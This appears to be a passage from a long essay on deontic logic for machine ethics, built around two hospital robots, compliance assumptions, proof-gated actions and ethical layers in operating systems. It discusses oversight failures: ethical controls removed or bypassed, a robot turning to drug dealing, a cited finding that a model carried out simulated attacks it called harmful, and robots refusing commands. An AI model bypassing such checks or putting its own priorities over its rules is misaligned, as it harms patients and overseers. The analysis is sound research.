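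The ability requirement still allows empty duties. Whatever is settled is true in all of R's best worlds, so R "ought" to see to it that today is Tuesday. If it is already settled that the drug is late, R2 ought to see to it that the drug is late. Stronger versions of the principle exclude such duties by requiring that P could also turn out false. The strongest, control, requires that the agent be able to guarantee either P or not-P, whichever it chooses. This seems too strict for a hospital. R2 may be able to guarantee that H2 gets the drug, but it can't guarantee that H2 goes without, since a nurse might bring it. Under the control requirement, R2 would have no duty to see that H2 gets the drug, because somebody else could help.

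### The axioms, and how close they come to SDL

In 2004, Yuko Murakami gave a complete set of axioms for the dominance ought, from which exactly the formulas true in all of Horty's models can be proved. The axioms about choice come from Xu. Settled and Does each obey the standard modal logic S5. For Does, this amounts to three principles: what R sees to is true; if R sees to something, then R sees to it that it does so; and if R doesn't see to something, then R sees to it that it doesn't. Every agent sees to whatever is settled. Independence is also an axiom, so if R1 can see to P and R2 can see to Q, then it is possible for both to do so at once.

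For duties, the following principles hold in all the models:

- If R ought to see to "if P then Q" and ought to see to P, then R ought to see to Q.
- If P is settled, R ought to see to it that P.
- If R ought to see to it that P, this is itself settled, so nobody can remove the duty by what they choose at that moment.
- If R ought to see to it that P, then R ought to see to it that R sees to it that P.
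- Ought implies can, in the ability version.

Ought(R, P) does not imply P, so a robot can fail to do its duty. Shea-Blymyer classes both SDL and the dominance ought as S5 logics, but this can't be right, because under S5 every duty would be fulfilled.

Most of the list looks like SDL with a robot's name attached to each obligation. Furbach and colleagues relied on a similar claim when they moved the hospital codes into SDL. The two logics agree exactly on which formulas are valid if there is only one agent and the formulas contain no operator except Ought and never put one obligation inside another. To turn an SDL countermodel into a STIT countermodel to the same formula, we keep only the actual world and its ideal worlds, make each world a separate option, and mark the ideal ones as best. To turn a STIT countermodel into an SDL one, we use R's best worlds as the ideal worlds.

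With several agents, one can still recover an SDL model by calling a world ideal if it is best for every agent. Independence ensures that at least one such world exists. Everything that any agent ought to see to is true in all of these worlds, so Ought(R, P) always implies OB P. This explains why the hospital rerun could reach the same four answers as the original with a simpler logic. The two logics differ in practice because OB P does not imply that there is an agent who ought to see to P.

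### Individual duties and joint outcomes

The cyclists Jade and Kai show the difference. When the law requires both to keep left, they pass safely in the only world that is best for both, so it ought to be that they don't collide. But each has a duty only to keep left, not to see to it that they don't collide, because neither can guarantee that alone.

The traffic law gives Jade a duty to keep left, which dominance can't derive from safety alone. Suppose the values are 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision. Keeping left is then better for Jade if Kai keeps left and worse if he keeps right. Neither option dominates, and Kai is in the same position, so neither has a duty to keep left, and they could collide without either having broken a duty. To derive Jade's duty from shared values, keeping left would have to score at least as high as keeping right even when Kai keeps right, which means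 a collision would have to score at least as high as passing safely on the wrong side. Such values would measure obedience to the traffic law, and an overseer who read them as a measure of harm would be badly misled.

In another kind of case, everyone has a clear duty but ends up worse off. Shea-Blymyer describes a game by Paolo Turrini and co-authors in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides how many shoes to give away without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs are consistent with counting an odd shoe as 1 and a pair as 3. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

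| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives 0** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Gives 1** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **Gives 2** | 0, 6 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other player does, a player does best by giving nothing: 2 rather than 1 or 0 in the left column, 4 rather than 3 or 1 in the middle, and 6 rather than 4 or 2 on the right. The same is true for the other player. If each ought to take the dominant option and does so, each keeps both shoes and gets 2, whereas each would get 3 if both gave one shoe away.

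One might blame the selfish payoffs, since Horty's own values are shared. Adding the two payoffs in each cell gives a shared value:

| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives 0** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Gives 1** | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **Gives 2** | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Now no row dominates another, so the players no longer have a duty to be selfish, but they have no duty to share either. Shared values remove the conflict of interest but not the coordination problem, so both players may still keep their shoes, for a total of 4, without doing anything wrong.

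The hospital example avoids both problems because its best outcome can be divided between the robots. R1 alone can guarantee that the life support stays on, and R2 alone can guarantee that the drug arrives on time. The premises make these two acts sufficient for the best outcome, so O* can assign one to each robot. Dominance also works on the stipulated ranking of outcomes, because keeping the life support on leads to a better outcome whether R2 delivers or delays, and prompt delivery leads to a better outcome whatever R1 does. If the four outcomes had values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst, Horty's rule would derive both of the duties in O* without a code. A ward where two robots have to lift a patient together would be a harder test, since one robot lifting alone might be worse than neither lifting.

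An obvious remedy is to add groups to the logic. A group sees to it that P if P is true in every world that belongs to all the options its members have picked. When Jade and Kai both keep left, they together see to it that they don't collide, though neither does so alone. The logic can then assign duties to groups. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte, in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, study a language with individual and collective obligations and sort its twenty-seven sublanguages by expressive power to find out which of these notions reduce to others. However, adding groups makes it much harder for a prover to answer questions in the logic.

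### What a prover can decide, and at what cost

A decidable logic has a decision procedure, but the procedure may be slow. Complexity theory measures how the procedure's running time grows with the length of the formula. The problem usually studied is satisfiability, the same consistency check that Furbach and colleagues ran on the hospital codes.

Balbiani and colleagues determined how hard it is to decide whether a formula has a model in STIT without time or duties. With one agent the problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic, and any formula that has a model has one whose size is at most quadratic in the formula's length. With two or more agents the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The proof allows for models with up to 2 to the power *n* worlds for a formula of *n* symbols, which is about 10 to the power 30 worlds for a hundred symbols. No algorithm can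 solve every case of this problem in polynomial time, a result that, unlike the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems, doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

The problem becomes much harder with two agents because one agent's options form the rows of a grid and the other's form the columns, and formulas with both agents' operators can describe very large grids. Adding duties can't make the problem easier, because every formula without duties is still a formula of the larger logic. The hospital has two robots, so it is already one of the harder cases.

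Reasoning about groups is harder than reasoning about individual agents. *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for three or more agents if the language has a "sees to it" operator for every group. The proof translates a logic already known to be undecidable, which describes moves through a space of three or more dimensions, where each move changes one coordinate. Changing only the first coordinate holds the others fixed, which corresponds to what the group of all agents except the first sees to. The proof therefore needs only the groups that leave out a single agent, plus the group of everyone. The paper also shows that, for three or more agents, no finite list of axioms with the usual rules captures the group logic.

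Three agents are enough to make the logic undecidable if its language can describe what groups see to. If the language mentions only what individuals see to, the logic stays decidable for any number of agents. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also report that if the groups in the language form a chain, each contained in the next, the problem is only NP-complete. They offer conjectures for most cases in between. Two robots and a nurse make three agents, so a ward that uses unrestricted reasoning about teamwork has no guarantee that the prover will halt.

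### The proof search of 2024

Murakami had shown that the logic of the dominance ought, with individual agents only, is decidable, but by an argument about the size of models. Lyon and van Berkel were the first to decide it by a search for proofs that always ends. Their algorithm tries to build a countermodel to the formula and turns a failure into a proof:

1. Start with one world and suppose the formula is false there.
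2. Break the formula into parts. If "P and Q" is false, then P is false or Q is false, so the search splits into two branches.
3. Add worlds where they are needed. If Ought(R, P) is false, R must have a best world in which P is false. Every agent also needs at least one best world, and any combination of options needs a world in common.
4. Fill in what follows. If one world of an option is best for R, mark the other worlds of that option as best too.
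5. Close a branch if some sentence would have to be both true and false at the same world.

If every branch closes, the steps, read in reverse, form a proof. If a branch stays open and no more steps apply, its worlds form a finite countermodel.

The difficulty is making sure the search stops. If each agent has at most two options, the formula "it is possible that agent 1 sees to p, or it is possible that agent 2 sees to q" has a countermodel with just one world, where p and q are both false. But a naive search keeps adding worlds forever, because each new world for agent 1 requires another for agent 2, and so on. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm checks whether a new world has the same formulas and the same marks for best as an earlier one on the same path. If so, it doesn't expand the new world, and the countermodel loops back to the earlier one. A formula has only finitely many parts, so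 worlds must eventually repeat.

The proof or countermodel is a certificate that someone else can check without trusting the program. Lyon and van Berkel apply the method to three tasks, using the example of Yara, who has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon.

*Duty checking* tests whether a particular duty follows from the premises. For example, the premises might be that Yara can walk to Kai's house and that walking would get her there on time. These don't establish that she ought to walk, so the search returns a countermodel that includes a world where she arrives on time another way, perhaps by bus. If the premise is instead that she can arrive on time only by walking, the search returns a proof that she ought to walk.

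*Compliance checking* tests whether a planned act breaks a duty. The prover searches the consequences of the premises for a duty not to do the act. Checking that the act is consistent with the premises isn't enough, because an agent can have a duty and break it without contradiction. Jade, for example, can have a duty to keep left but still keep right. When Yara considers taking the car, the premises yield no duty not to take it, so the act passes. This is partly because the premises don't include how long the drive takes. Adding the premise that the car would certainly arrive after noon would yield a duty not to take it.

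*Joint fulfilment checking* tests whether an agent can meet all its duties in the circumstances. Yara has also promised to collect a package for Lisa, but the post office closes at noon, so she can't keep both promises. The prover derives a contradiction from the two duties and the fact that they exclude each other. From this the overseer learns that the duties can't both be met, but not which promise Yara should keep.

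All three worked examples have a single agent, though the method can handle several. Lyon and van Berkel consider the certificates best suited to experts, so a ward manager might need someone to explain a countermodel in terms of patients and drugs. They also concede that logical methods may not suit decisions that must be made quickly.

The complexity results describe the worst case, so they don't refute the 2006 expectation of Bringsjord and colleagues that provers could quickly handle up to four million formulas. Programs for propositional logic often cope with millions of formulas even though their problem is NP-complete, and most of a hospital's premises would be simple facts about rooms, times and patients. But the 2006 estimate concerned formulas with variables, such as the rule that "later than" is transitive, and the logic that Lyon and van Berkel prove decidable has no variables.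 Stating that one rule without variables for a thousand events takes a thousand cubed, or a billion, formulas. Adding variables and quantifiers removes the guarantee that the search will end. Lyon and van Berkel leave building and evaluating provers based on their algorithm to future work, so their paper has no running times to compare with the estimate.

An engineer could give the prover only the premises that seem relevant to a question. The proof that O* secures the best outcome needed only a few of them. Any duty that follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them, so a duty the prover finds is genuine. A compliance check is less safe, because an act passes when the prover finds no duty against it, and the engineer may have left out the premise that would have produced that duty.

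## From what a robot ought to do to what it does

The proof that O* secures the best outcome on the ward relies on one step, the compliance assumption, to get from what the robots ought to do to what they actually do. Without that assumption, the proof establishes only what they ought to do.

### Stringent obligations

Bringsjord and colleagues state the assumption in an unusual, doubled form. For each of the two robots it reads:

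Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P)

If a robot R ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then R sees to it that P. Such an obligation is called stringent. For example, you may simply be obliged to arrive at a meeting on time, but your obligation is more severe if you ought to see to it that you are obliged to be there. This sounds like a limited guarantee, under which a robot might neglect an ordinary obligation but never a stringent one.

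In the logic they use, however, the two kinds of duty are the same. In Lyon and van Berkel's models, Ought(R, P) means that P is true in all of R's best worlds, and these are the same whichever world of the moment we evaluate the sentence at. Ought(R, P) is therefore true at every world of the moment or at none, and the equivalence follows in two steps:

1. Suppose Ought(R, P) is true. Then it is true at every world, including all of R's best worlds, so Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) is true as well.
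2. Suppose Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) is true. Then Ought(R, P) is true at all of R's best worlds. R has at least one best world, so Ought(R, P) is true there, and therefore everywhere.

The premise thus covers every duty the robots have. The meeting example seems to show a difference because it involves time. It may be that someone ought to accept an invitation, but she has no obligation to attend until she accepts. A model of a single moment cannot represent that change.

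The equivalence helps the hospital proof because the four codes impose only plain duties, but an ordinary first-order prover can't use it unaided. In the encoding that the 2006 paper sketches for such provers, an obligation is only a name built with the function "o", and nothing connects the name of a duty with the name of the doubled duty. If an engineer enters the four codes in plain form and the compliance assumption in doubled form, she will get no proof for O* until she adds a rule linking the two forms.

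Bringsjord and colleagues also suggest that a person working with an interactive prover could establish the assumption, because it has the same form as the modal theorem that if P is possibly necessary, then P is necessary. A counterpart of that theorem does hold here. If it is possible that R ought to see to it that P, then R ought to see to it that P, because the duty has the same truth value at every world. But the conclusion is still a duty, and the formula is no longer a theorem if Does(R, P) replaces that conclusion. Lyon and van Berkel's cyclist Jade provides a countermodel. The law obliges her to keep left, and this duty is stringent, as all duties are in this logic. She is able to keep left, but she keeps right.

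### A premise about tonight or an axiom of the logic

With the doubling removed, the compliance assumption is Ought(R, P) → Does(R, P). What it means depends on where it is supposed to hold.

The claim may be only about the actual world, that is, how this night on the ward turns out. On this reading, it means that R1 and R2 do their duty tonight. Worlds in which R1 ends the life support remain in the model, because R1 could have done so. The hospital proof needs only two instances of the claim, one for R1 and the life support and one for R2 and the drug. We could also move both instances into the conclusion, so that O* entails that if both robots do their duty, the outcome is (+!!). The result is then plainly about the code, and it would be equally true of a hospital whose robots ignored all their rules.

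An engineer might instead add the assumption as an axiom, so that it holds at every world of the moment. This has a drastic effect:

1. Suppose R ought to see to it that P.
2. The duty has the same truth value everywhere, so R has it at every world.
3. By the axiom, R sees to it that P at every world.
4. Whatever R sees to is true, so P is true at every world. P is settled.

The converse already holds in the logic, since an agent ought to see to whatever is settled, so "R ought to see to it that P" and "P is settled" are now equivalent. If O* is in force and each outcome label applies only in its own row, only the top row of the ward's four worlds remains. R1 can no longer end the life support, and neither robot has a choice. Van Berkel and Lyon describe stricter versions of "ought implies can", on which a duty requires that P could also turn out false. Under those versions, the robots would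 have no duties.

The axiom can also produce wrong answers. Suppose the engineer records that R1 is able to keep the life support on, then asks whether J, the code under which R1 ought to end it, guarantees the best outcome. With the axiom, J implies that it is settled that R1 ends the life support, which contradicts the recorded ability. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so the prover can derive that J guarantees the best outcome. No contradiction arises if the compliance assumption concerns only the actual world, because R1 can end the life support under J while still being able to keep it on.

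This mistake is easy to make because the difference lies only in where the engineer writes the formula. The description logic that Furbach and colleagues used keeps statements about one named world separate from axioms about all worlds, but the first-order encoding of 2006 does not. In that encoding, the predicate T marks a formula as a theorem, and theorems hold at every world. A rule that applies T to "R does x" whenever T applies to "R ought to do x" would therefore make the robot's good conduct logically necessary.

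Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, draws a related distinction between physical constraints and norms. A concrete barrier stops a car, whereas a red light only forbids the driver to go on, and the prohibition still applies if the driver ignores it. The compliance axiom treats the hospital's code as a barrier. The hospital could try to make this accurate by building R1 so that it physically cannot end life support without authorisation. The guarantee would then come from the robot's construction, and the proof would not need the word "ought".

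### What the rerun in standard deontic logic proves

The rerun in standard deontic logic contains no compliance assumption of either kind, so its result for O* concerns only ideal worlds. A model with two worlds shows how the actual ward can differ:

| | Actual world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in force | O and O* | O and O* |
| R1 | ends life support | keeps life support on |
| R2 | delivers the drug on time | delivers the drug on time |
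| Outcome that is true | (-!) | (+!!) |

The world on the right is the only ideal world for both worlds. We can check the premises one group at a time:

- Every world has an ideal world, as the logic requires.
- The rules for J and J* hold because neither code is in force.
- O* brings O into force. O requires that R2 deliver on time in every ideal world, and it does. O* requires that R1 keep the life support on in every ideal world, and it does.
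- Each world has the outcome that its row in the table of outcomes assigns to it, so the outcome formulas hold in both worlds, and the copies with OB in front hold too.

All the premises are true and O* is in force. It ought to be that the outcome is (+!!), but R1 has ended H1's life support. The model also works for the version that treats the outcome formulas as general axioms, since every formula holds in both worlds.

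Furbach and colleagues treat this gap correctly in their other example, in which a man steals although he ought not to. They explain that his punishment takes place in the ideal world that corresponds to the actual one. R1 is in the same position as the thief.

To ask what will happen tonight, one can replace the sentence "not-(+!!) is permitted" in their test with plain "not-(+!!)". The model above satisfies the new set, so O* fails the test. Two further sentences about the actual ward make it pass. In the notation of description logic, the sentence for R1 is

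∃r.act(R1, term) ⊔ ¬act(R1, term)

In other words, either R1 ends life support in some ideal world or R1 does not end it in the actual world. O* rules out the first alternative, so the life support stays on. With a matching sentence for R2, the drug arrives on time, so (+!!) follows and the set is unsatisfiable. The extra formulas would hardly slow the prover down, but the hospital needs evidence that they are true.

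### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord and colleagues intend their method to supply that evidence through the way the robot works. They write that a formalised code, "when implemented in the robots", would satisfy their two conditions, that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform the relevant obligatory ones. This claim depends heavily on what "implemented" means.

The main mechanism is a check between deciding and acting. A planner proposes an act, the prover searches for a proof that the act is permissible, and the robot performs the act only if the prover finds one. If the premises are consistent, an act may be provably permissible, provably forbidden or neither. If it is neither, the robot suspends its behaviour and humans decide whether the act is permissible.

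For R1, the gate does what the compliance assumption requires. Under O*, R1 ought to keep the life support on, so the statement that R1 may end it contradicts the premises. A sound prover can't derive that statement from consistent premises, so the gate stays shut. If the gate works and R1 has no other way to reach the switch, R1 fulfils its duty however bad its planner is.

R2 has a duty to deliver the drug, but a gate can only prevent acts. If R2's planner never proposes the delivery, the gate has nothing to examine and H2 stays in pain. So the gate helps meet the condition that robots take only permissible actions. To perform obligatory actions, R2 also needs a program that searches for its duties and starts the required acts, and the search has to finish before the drug is due.

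A gate also needs an extensive code. The prover can derive from O* that R1 may keep the life support on and that R2 may deliver the drug, because whatever an agent ought to do is also permitted. But O* has no rule about turning H1 in her bed, so the prover cannot show that R1 may do this, and the gate blocks it. Engineers would have to write rules permitting every ordinary nursing task. They could instead let an act pass whenever the prover finds no duty against it, as in Lyon and van Berkel's compliance check. The robot could then start work with a much shorter code, but the gate would no longer stop harmful acts that nobody had thought to forbid.

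A gate that requires proof that an act is permitted can still allow the wrong act if the proof describes the act too loosely. In this logic, P is permitted for R if P is true in at least one of R's best worlds. Suppose R2 can enter H2's room with or without the drug, and only entering with the drug is best. "R2 enters the room" is then permitted, so a gate that checks only this sentence will also allow R2 to enter without the drug. This can't happen if the sentence is true in only one of R2's options. Permission then means that this option contains a best world, and in Lyon and van Berkel's models, an option that contains one best world consists entirely of best worlds. The gate therefore has to check a description detailed enough to single out the option the robot is about to take.

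Suspension can break a duty too. If R2 is still waiting for its overseers when H2's drug is due, it delays the drug, which O* forbids. The engineers could avoid this by choosing a fallback, such as calling a nurse to bring the drug, and proving beforehand that the fallback meets R2's duty in time. That proof would depend on a premise about the nurse.

### Ethics in the operating system

An ethical check secures compliance only if every action has to pass through it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, illustrate the danger of actions bypassing the check with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company whose robots care for the dying buys an empathy add-on called COLT and installs it after judging that it poses no ethical risk. One patient, who has leukaemia and at most three months to live, has a six-year-old daughter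 who will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT instructs it to do the same. In a second story, terrorists steal a NATO robot and discard its ethical controls, which ran on top of the operating system.

Their remedy is an ethical layer inside every robot's operating system, between the sensors and motors and all higher-level programs. This layer would have to approve every action and, ideally, every change to the software, including new modules.

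To make such checks possible, each module comes with a list of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, plus a list of what it knows. The module itself may be a neural network or anything else. A weak check combines the lists of one module with the robot's general knowledge and looks for a contradiction. The check that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recommend combines the lists of all modules with the robot's own ethical rules. They demonstrate the difference on the drug story, with these premises:

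- From COLT: the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs.
- From a module that gathers information: the patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to get any.
- From the robot's general knowledge: it takes care of the patient's needs; if it does so and the patient needs money, it gives money; to give money it must have money; to have money it must sell drugs or do something legal; and selling drugs is illegal.
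- From the robot's own rules: illegal acts are forbidden.

Each module passes the weak check, but all the premises together imply that the robot sells drugs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that SNARK, an automatic theorem prover, found the inconsistency.

The example relies on the compliance assumption without stating it. COLT contains only a duty to take care of the patient's needs, but the robot's general knowledge includes the statement that it does so. And in standard deontic logic, which the chapter uses for its exposition, an illegal act doesn't contradict a prohibition on illegal acts. The premises as listed are consistent and describe a robot that breaks its own rule. They become inconsistent if we add that the robot obeys the rule, or that its circumstances are the same in every ideal world. Either addition makes sense when checking whether a robot could meet all its duties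 at once. But passing the check shows only that the modules' duties are compatible, and the robot may still fail to perform them.

When the layer finds a contradiction, it can reject the new module or look for the smallest set of changes that restores consistency. But the number of changes is a poor guide here, because deleting the rule against illegal acts would repair the drug example in a single change. The engineers would therefore have to specify some rules that no repair may change.

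Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had not built such a layer, because their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots. They were working on a system of layered checks for an existing robot platform. It starts with a quick check, then reasons by analogy with earlier decisions, and then uses two increasingly expressive logics. They concede that the system falls short of their own requirement, because the robot uses it only when a situation appears ethically charged. They compare removable ethical software to the speed limiters in cars, many of which an owner can easily disable without making the car harder to drive. Embedding the rules more deeply would make them harder to remove, though a skilled enough thief might replace the whole operating system.

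The ethical layer is also software, so it may contain errors. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took encouragement from the formal verification of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls everything else. They expected a kernel with an ethical layer to be harder to verify, and thought the main obstacle was that very few people are trained to do this work.

### Why no program can check every robot

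A hospital might prefer to examine a robot's entire program before the robot starts work, but no algorithm can do this correctly for all programs. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) prove this in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, using a variant of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about a runaway trolley and a switch. An engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its complete source code. The software may be sound, or it may on some particular input send a train onto a track where people are working. A robot has to release the engineer if the software is sound and keep her in custody if it is malicious. Although the case involves no moral dilemma, hidden information or chance, no algorithm can decide every such case correctly.

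The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose some program H could always do this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes another program's code as input and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own code, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H can't exist.

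One might hope to escape this result by accepting only software that is sure to stop quickly. Englert and colleagues show that this doesn't help, even if the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Take any program B and input y for which we want to know whether B stops:

1. Write a new program A that accepts any string of symbols and counts its length, n.
2. Let A imitate the first n steps of B on y.
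3. If B stops within those steps, A goes to a special line of code. Otherwise A ends without reaching that line.

A always finishes in time proportional to n. It reaches the special line on some input if and only if B eventually stops on y, since a long enough input gives A time to run all of B's steps. A checker that could determine whether A ever reaches the line would therefore solve the halting problem.

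In the railway case, the program's special line sends the train onto the closed track, and in the hospital it could switch off H1's life support. A checker can discover a bad program of this kind by trying inputs in order until it reaches the harmful one. If the program is safe, the trials never end, and the robot in the story would keep an innocent engineer in custody forever. Lyon and van Berkel's deontic prover can always decide whether a duty follows from premises in their logic, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever break that duty.

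Two facts limit the practical force of the theorem. First, it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real robot has finitely many possible states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but the number of states doubles with every bit of memory, so the check would take impractically long. Second, the theorem is about the worst case. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the programs that defeat a checker may be rare and artificial, and explain that even defining "most programs" is hard.

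The better reply is that a hospital can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, so it doesn't have to judge every program that anyone might write. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is routine, since the computer only has to confirm that each step follows a rule. However, the hospital will turn away some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them.

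The gate strengthens this reply. It may be undecidable whether an arbitrary planner will ever ask to end H1's life support, but if no request can reach the switch without a valid proof of permission, the hospital doesn't need to know. It has to verify the gate and the connections to the motors, which are much smaller than the planner. Similarly, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note in a footnote that if engineers recast programs as searches for proofs, they need conventional verification only for the small piece of code that checks the proofs.

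Englert and colleagues also worry that governments will misuse the theorem. After an autonomous weapon commits a crime, its owners might call the failure "*provably* unavoidable". But the theorem shows only that no general checker exists, so it doesn't excuse anyone for deploying a weapon whose particular program they had not verified.

### Knowing a norm and following it

The gate keeps ethical rules outside the planner. Sifakis's proposed design for autonomous agents instead puts the norms that apply to an agent in its knowledge base, along with its goals and a value system that assigns costs and benefits. The agent consults all of these when it compares plans. Sifakis states that an agent which understands a norm and takes it into account may still violate it because another goal has higher priority.

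If R1 worked this way, storing O* in its memory would not be enough to support the compliance assumption. R1 could correctly derive that it ought to keep H1's life support on, but give more weight to five transplants and switch it off. Someone who saw only the result couldn't tell whether R1 lacked the rule or had given it too little weight. Engineers would have to add the rule to the knowledge base in the first case and change R1's priorities in the second. Sifakis therefore wants engineers to be able to inspect an agent's knowledge and reasoning, but concedes that this access doesn't guarantee compliance.

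There is recent evidence of such a gap in language models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often carried out attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests even where it answered, when asked directly, that the attacks would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, so a model's correct answers about harm are weak evidence that it will avoid causing it.

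### Refusing a command

Complying with an ethical code sometimes means disobeying a person. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys its user may be unsafe. A robot guide dog should refuse the command "go" at a green light if a car is about to run a red light. A nurse robot should ignore a request for water if another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest and no other robot is close. The paper distinguishes commands from norms, which rest on values or reasons and have mechanisms for monitoring and punishing violations. Users, by contrast, don't have to justify their commands and have few ways to enforce them.

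Slavkovik and colleagues want the machine to give reasons for every refusal, because machines make mistakes too and people should sometimes be able to overrule them. They propose these rules:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | no |
| Danger to the user | yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | no |
| Damage to the machine | in an emergency |
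| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | yes |
| The task is inefficient | in an emergency |

A user who overrides an ethical or legal refusal must understand that the machine will violate a norm, and must accept liability. The proposal is an early sketch and isn't fully consistent. According to the table, the guide dog's owner could insist on crossing, because the danger is to the user. But in discussing the same example, the paper says the user should have no choice when obedience would directly cause serious harm to the user or anyone else.

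The hospital case has a similar gap. If a manager orders R1 to end H1's life support so that others can have her organs, the act endangers another person, which rules out overriding R1's refusal, but it is also illegal, which allows an override. If the manager can override the refusal, the compliance assumption fails, and O* is no longer guaranteed to lead to the best outcome. The ban on harming others would have to take priority.

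A complete ban on ending life support would go too far, because doctors sometimes have good reason to withdraw it. Bringsjord and colleagues allow for this by defining "term" as ending H1's life support without human authorisation. Authorised withdrawal is then a different act, and O* has no rule about it. The guarantee therefore depends on how R1 checks whether an order is authorised, and a stolen password could defeat it.

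## Codes and duties that conflict

A real ward might have two of the four hospital codes in force at once, perhaps because the finance office adopted one and the ethics committee another.

Suppose J and O are both in force. J obliges R1 to end H1's life support, and O obliges R2 to deliver H2's drug on time. The robots can do both, so the premises are consistent. If they comply, the outcome is (-!), in which H2 is comfortable and H1 dies. This outcome is terrible, but a consistency check would not flag the pair because it only detects contradictions.

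The other ways of combining a harsh code with a benevolent one are contradictory, since J* includes J and O* includes O:

| Codes in force | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and O | end life support | deliver the drug | yes |
| J and O* | end it and keep it on | deliver the drug | no |
| J* and O | end life support | delay the drug and deliver it on time | no |
| J* and O* | end it and keep it on | delay the drug and deliver it on time | no |

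### The empty guarantee

With J* and O* both in force, a prover can derive the best outcome in a few lines:

1. J* gives Ought(R1, term).
2. O* gives Ought(R1, not-term).
3. In this logic nobody can have both duties, because R1 has at least one best option, and term and not-term would both have to be true throughout it. So step 2 implies that Ought(R1, term) is false.
4. From step 1 it follows that either Ought(R1, term) or (+!!) is true.
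5. By step 3 the first alternative is false, so (+!!) is true.

The derivation doesn't depend on what (+!!) means, so replacing it with (-!!) gives a proof of the worst outcome. Logicians call this explosion. An overseer who asks only whether J* and O* together guarantee the best outcome will get a valid proof that they do, and may well deploy the robots.

The satisfiability test that Furbach and colleagues ran in standard deontic logic (SDL) has the same weakness. When J* and O* are both in force, the premises are already unsatisfiable even without the permission for not-(+!!), so the pair passes the test.

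The consistency check therefore has to run before each query. Checking only at installation isn't enough, because new facts can make a consistent code contradictory.

When the check fails, the overseers could repair the code. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, defends a Kantian version of this policy for legal duties. On this view, justice requires a consistent system of rights and duties, so a conflict between two strict legal obligations shows that the law needs revision, not that someone has to break one of them. Wright also argues that public institutions should make the revision, since nobody has the authority to settle other people's rights alone. This is sound advice for J* and O*, but it doesn't settle what R1 should do before any institution has met. It also doesn't cover conflicts that arise because somebody has broken a rule that needs no revision.

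### Duties that begin with a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once another duty has been broken. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method makes no provision for such duties. Their two conditions describe robots that never do wrong, but the robots will work with people who sometimes do. They illustrate the problem with a hospital version of a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

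1. OB operate. It ought to be that Jones performs lifesaving surgery.
2. OB(operate → tell). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. not-operate → OB not-tell. If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. not-operate. Jones doesn't operate.

The situation is entirely possible, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has occurred in some hospital. In SDL it is contradictory:

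5. From 2, by the axiom that distributes OB over "if ... then": OB operate → OB tell.
6. From 1 and 5: OB tell.
7. From 3 and 4: OB not-tell.
8. Lines 6 and 7 contradict the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The contradiction arises only with line 4, so an engineer who tested the three rules before the shift began would have found them consistent. If the ward keeps all its premises in one set, the contradiction affects far more than Jones's patient. Once Jones fails to operate, the prover can also derive that R1 may end H1's life support, and a gate that requires a proof of permission will let R1 do so.

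Line 6 derives one duty from another, which logicians call deontic detachment, and line 7 derives a duty from a fact, which is factual detachment. A robot that handles messages to patients needs factual detachment, because it has to determine what to do now that there will be no operation. Much of the literature on the paradox is about how to restrict one kind of detachment without losing the other.

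The theft puzzle that Furbach and colleagues ran through their prover, Hyper, is similar. Their three versions are:

| In English | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ought not to steal | OB not-steal | OB not-steal | OB not-steal |
| He steals | steal | steal | steal |
| If he steals, he ought to be punished | steal → OB punish | OB(steal → punish) | steal → OB punish |
| If he doesn't, he ought not to be punished | OB(not-steal → not-punish) | OB(not-steal → not-punish) | not-steal → OB not-punish |
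| Result | inconsistent | consistent, but the third line follows from the first | consistent, but the fourth line follows from the second |

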